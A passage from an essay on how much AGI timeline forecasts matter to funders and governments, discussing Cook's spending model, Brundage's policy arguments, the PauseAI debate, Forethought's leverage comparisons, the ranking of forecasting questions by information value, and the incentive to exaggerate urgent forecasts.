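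These gains come from a complete reversal of belief, which research rarely produces. If a funder thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and can choose only between these two plans, her best choice is the medium plan, which gives her 0.175 on average. If she could find out which forecast was right before choosing, she would average 0.1925, or 10% more. The improvement would be smaller if she could also choose a compromise plan. A funder who is already 90% sure of short timelines would improve her result by only about 2%, because she thinks it unlikely that she is wrong, though she has more to gain if she is.

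Cook found that changing a belief by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and that even moving from 40% to 60% made very little. A small change in belief changes the best spending plan only slightly, and a slightly wrong plan does almost as well as the best one. A funder should therefore pay for research that might show whether to expect general AI around 2027 or around 2039, but not for research that can only distinguish 2027 from 2028.

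Forecasting also takes time. If a researcher has five years left and spends one of them studying timelines, she has to be 25% more productive in the other four to make up for it.

All the model's parameters are Cook's guesses, and its forecast dates are outdated. The short forecast gave a one in four chance of general AI by 2025, and its median is now only a year away. Anyone using the model today would have to rerun it with new dates.

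One of his findings probably depends less on the dates. He thought AI safety funders were spending much less than even the medium forecast justified, so they should have spent more whichever forecast was right. Switching from their actual spending to the best plan would have gained them about as much as the largest gain from a better forecast.

### Policies that do not depend on the date

Miles Brundage (2022), then at OpenAI, made a similar argument about policy in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. He listed things to do as quickly as possible, including assessing risks more rigorously, getting developers to talk to one another, bringing competent people into government and starting on serious regulation. He accepted that a government would act differently if general AI were one year away rather than a hundred, but thought the right actions were mostly the same across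 a more reasonable range of timelines.

In his experience, advance knowledge helps less than people expect. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, and they were right. They still had to examine each system when it arrived, coordinate with other organisations and explain the risks to people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. He thinks nobody could have anticipated some of those risks.

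Readers of the essay suggested exceptions. One pointed out that some measures are expensive enough to use up a funder's whole budget. If general AI is twice as likely to arrive within ten years, it can be worth spending twice as much on something that would be ready by then. Brundage agreed that funding a favoured AI laboratory might be an example. A safety researcher said that with five years left he would scale up the best existing methods, with ten he would look for new ideas, and with twenty he would train other people. He thought the difference between five and ten years mattered much more than the difference between twenty and twenty-five.

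Brundage asked for realistic cases in which different dates would lead to substantially different policies. The timetables of AI laws provide one. A government that expects a dangerous capability in two years has time for a law like New York's, which took 22 months, but not for rules like the EU's for high-risk AI systems, which will have taken 79 months. If it expects the capability in seven years, it has time for either. Brundage could reply that both governments should start drafting today. That is true for measures that do little harm if adopted too early, but not for something like a ban on publishing model weights.

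### Is enough already known?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In a 2025 online discussion, she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. In her view, a measure that looks good or bad depending on the latest forecast is probably a poor one. She had seen people give up projects that would have achieved the most in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They were treating the median date as a deadline, even though there was a 50% chance that the event would come later.

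Several people thought the date does matter. One wanted to know whether the current US administration would make the most important decisions about AI, because that affects which politicians campaigners should try to win over. He also thought the date would help people decide whether they had time for a long degree, and help donors decide when to spend. Another thought it mattered whether general AI was two, five or twenty years away, but that the evidence was too weak to support a more precise forecast. Neither needed a forecast accurate to the month.

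The sharpest disagreement was about when to ask for a pause. One participant cited the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore thought that nobody could time a campaign so precisely, and that politicians would accept the idea more readily in a crisis if they had heard it before. A supporter added that American presidents gain influence when they get laws through Congress. That is some evidence against saving influence for later, but a president is not much like a small campaign group, and the group has not yet won anything.

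Elmore's position makes sense for someone who already shares her view of the danger. Legislators who doubt the danger have reason to want more evidence, but they need evidence about what general AI would do and whether people could control it. A more exact date for its arrival would not help them much.

### Who should prepare for which date?

Even if nobody can settle the date, different people can prepare for different dates. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It compares them by leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that date were right. To decide where to put the effort, a planner multiplies each date's leverage by its probability.

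The better the future would otherwise be, the more preventing an AI takeover is worth. Two researchers estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. One put its value 29% higher if AI automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, and the other put it 54% higher. If the two dates are equally likely, work aimed at 2027 must reduce the risk of takeover by at least 1.29 to 1.54 times as much as the same work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. If 2035 is twice as likely, work aimed at 2027 must reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

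Leaving aside how likely each date is, Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers achieve that much more on the short timeline, because they can start at once. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, while over a longer period they can build organisations and train people. A government has both experienced staff and money, so it could ask the staff to prepare for 2027 and plan its largest investments for 2035 without first deciding which forecast is right.

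The figures are weak. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one researcher valued the 2027 case at 0.21 and the other at 0.044, almost a fivefold difference. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their ranking also relies on judgements that many people would dispute, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. The point about staff and money doesn't depend on these figures.

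### Which questions are worth asking?

A government that pays for forecasts has to decide which questions to ask. On forecasting websites, the questions people find interesting get the most attention, and policymakers may learn very little from the answers. In the Conditional Trees project, McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by how much the answers would change a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

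Each forecaster gave her present estimate of that risk, p, the chance c that the answer to a question would be yes, and her estimate of the risk after a yes, a. These determine what her estimate would be after a no, b. The share of her uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove is

[c × D(a) + (1 − c) × D(b)] ÷ H

where D(x) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) measures how far her estimate moves, and H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty she started with. An answer that settled the matter would score 100%, and one that left her estimate unchanged would score zero.

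One question was whether, by 2030, a panel of experts would believe that pathogens able to cause human extinction were possible and would soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. Eight superforecasters gave this a 39% chance on average. A yes would multiply their estimate of extinction from AI by an average of 1.9, and the question scored 1.37%. Five AI experts gave it a 25% chance. A yes would lower their estimate, multiplying it by 0.8, and the question scored 0.18%. It was therefore several times as informative for the superforecasters as for the AI experts.

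Popular questions on forecasting websites scored lower than 1.37%. For example, the question of whether an AI would pass a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 scored 0.27% with the superforecasters. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the project's interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A government could probably learn more by choosing better questions than by hiring more people to answer the usual ones.

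The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It scored 3.55%, but one forecaster's answers gave it 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The forecaster whose answers gave it 25% thought the event very unlikely but would have raised his estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened.

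People can also disagree about whether an answer should raise or lower their estimate of a risk. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, why the experts thought a serious AI incident would mean a higher risk of extinction, given that such an incident might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that in another of its projects a similar group expected the risk to be lower after incidents that killed many people or did great damage.

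A government would get a different ranking if it scored questions by how much they improved its decisions. In the original grid example, it starts with a 10% chance of onset and prepares fully if the chance rises above 12.5%. Suppose the answer to one question has a one in ten chance of ruling out onset, and otherwise raises the chance to 11.1%. By the formula, the question removes 3.4% of the uncertainty, but it is worth nothing because the government does nothing in either case. The answer to another question is equally likely to raise the chance to 13% or lower it to 7%. That question removes 1.6% of the uncertainty, but it is worth 0.2 units because half the time the answer leads the government to prepare.

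Scoring questions this way takes more work, because officials have to say what they would do after each answer. The project was already expensive, and the institute suggests asking fewer questions in future. Officials could save forecasters a lot of work by first discarding every question whose answer would not change their plans.

### Forecasts that persuade

In October 2024, Brundage wrote that he had changed his mind about the value of forecasting. He still thought many policies were right whatever the exact date. But he now believed that most policymakers will not act unless they see a problem as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. He compared AI with the many warnings about pandemics before covid-19.

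A forecast can therefore be useful for persuading others even when it would not change what an expert recommends or when she wants to start. In the version of the grid example with partial preparation, an energy minister who puts the chance of onset at 10% should prepare partially, and a study confirming her estimate would not change her plans. But if the finance minister thinks the chance is 2%, he will refuse to pay. If the study convinces him that it is 10%, the government prepares and its expected cost falls from 8.5 to 7.5, so the study is worth 1 unit.

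This also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Partial preparation makes sense if the chance is above 6.7%. If the energy minister thinks it is 5% but wants the money anyway, she will get it by persuading her colleague that it is 10%. If her 5% is right, the government will lose half a unit on average by preparing. A forecaster who wants to influence a decision benefits when people believe her, and they may not find out for years whether she was right. She will also get more attention for an early date or a vivid disaster than for a wide range of dates.

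Warnings can become exaggerated without anyone intending it. According to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, policy organisations usually hedge carefully, but the caveats get lost in hurried meetings and media coverage, and people remember the dire scenario. Warnings about AI-aided pathogens left some decision-makers with a greater sense of urgency than the evidence justified. The article raises the concern that these decision-makers may now disbelieve newer, better-supported warnings.

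Two months after changing his mind, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to arrive within a few years. He admitted that he had no airtight argument. He also wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which passed without it. The missed deadline doesn't show that his forecast was wrong, since he was saying what the country needed and the few years are not yet over. But a busy legislator may remember only being told that time was up and then seeing nothing obvious happen.

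Urgent forecasts may not persuade policymakers. Seifert points out in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that policymakers constantly hear from experts on dozens of subjects who predict catastrophe within two to four years unless someone acts. He thinks their priorities come from their two to five closest confidants, or from a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. If so, an hour with a minister's adviser may achieve more than another month of refining a model. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about the problem. This is only a guess, but such conversations cost little compared with most research.

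A persuasive forecast can also reach the wrong audience. One participant in the PauseAI discussion feared that investors who heard that powerful AI was near would put more money into the race to build it. Another had worried about this before publishing a paper on AI progress, but said his fears had not come true. He said investors who took the forecast seriously had mostly funded smaller companies that build products on existing models. This is one person's impression, and he may not have heard from the largest investors.

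AI companies use urgent forecasts too. OpenAI's *AI policy window* tells policymakers that time is running out to establish durable safeguards before AI capabilities spread. The company knows more about its own models than any outsider, so its warning deserves attention. But it also has a commercial interest in the content of the rules, and policymakers who are told to hurry have less time to examine them. A government can accept the company's evidence that AI is advancing quickly and still seek advice elsewhere on which rules to adopt.

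Governments can limit exaggeration by paying forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two and publishing their scores. They should also publish each forecast, with its full range, before anyone uses it to argue for a budget. An energy minister who wants her colleague to believe 10% would then have to explain why the official forecast is 5%.
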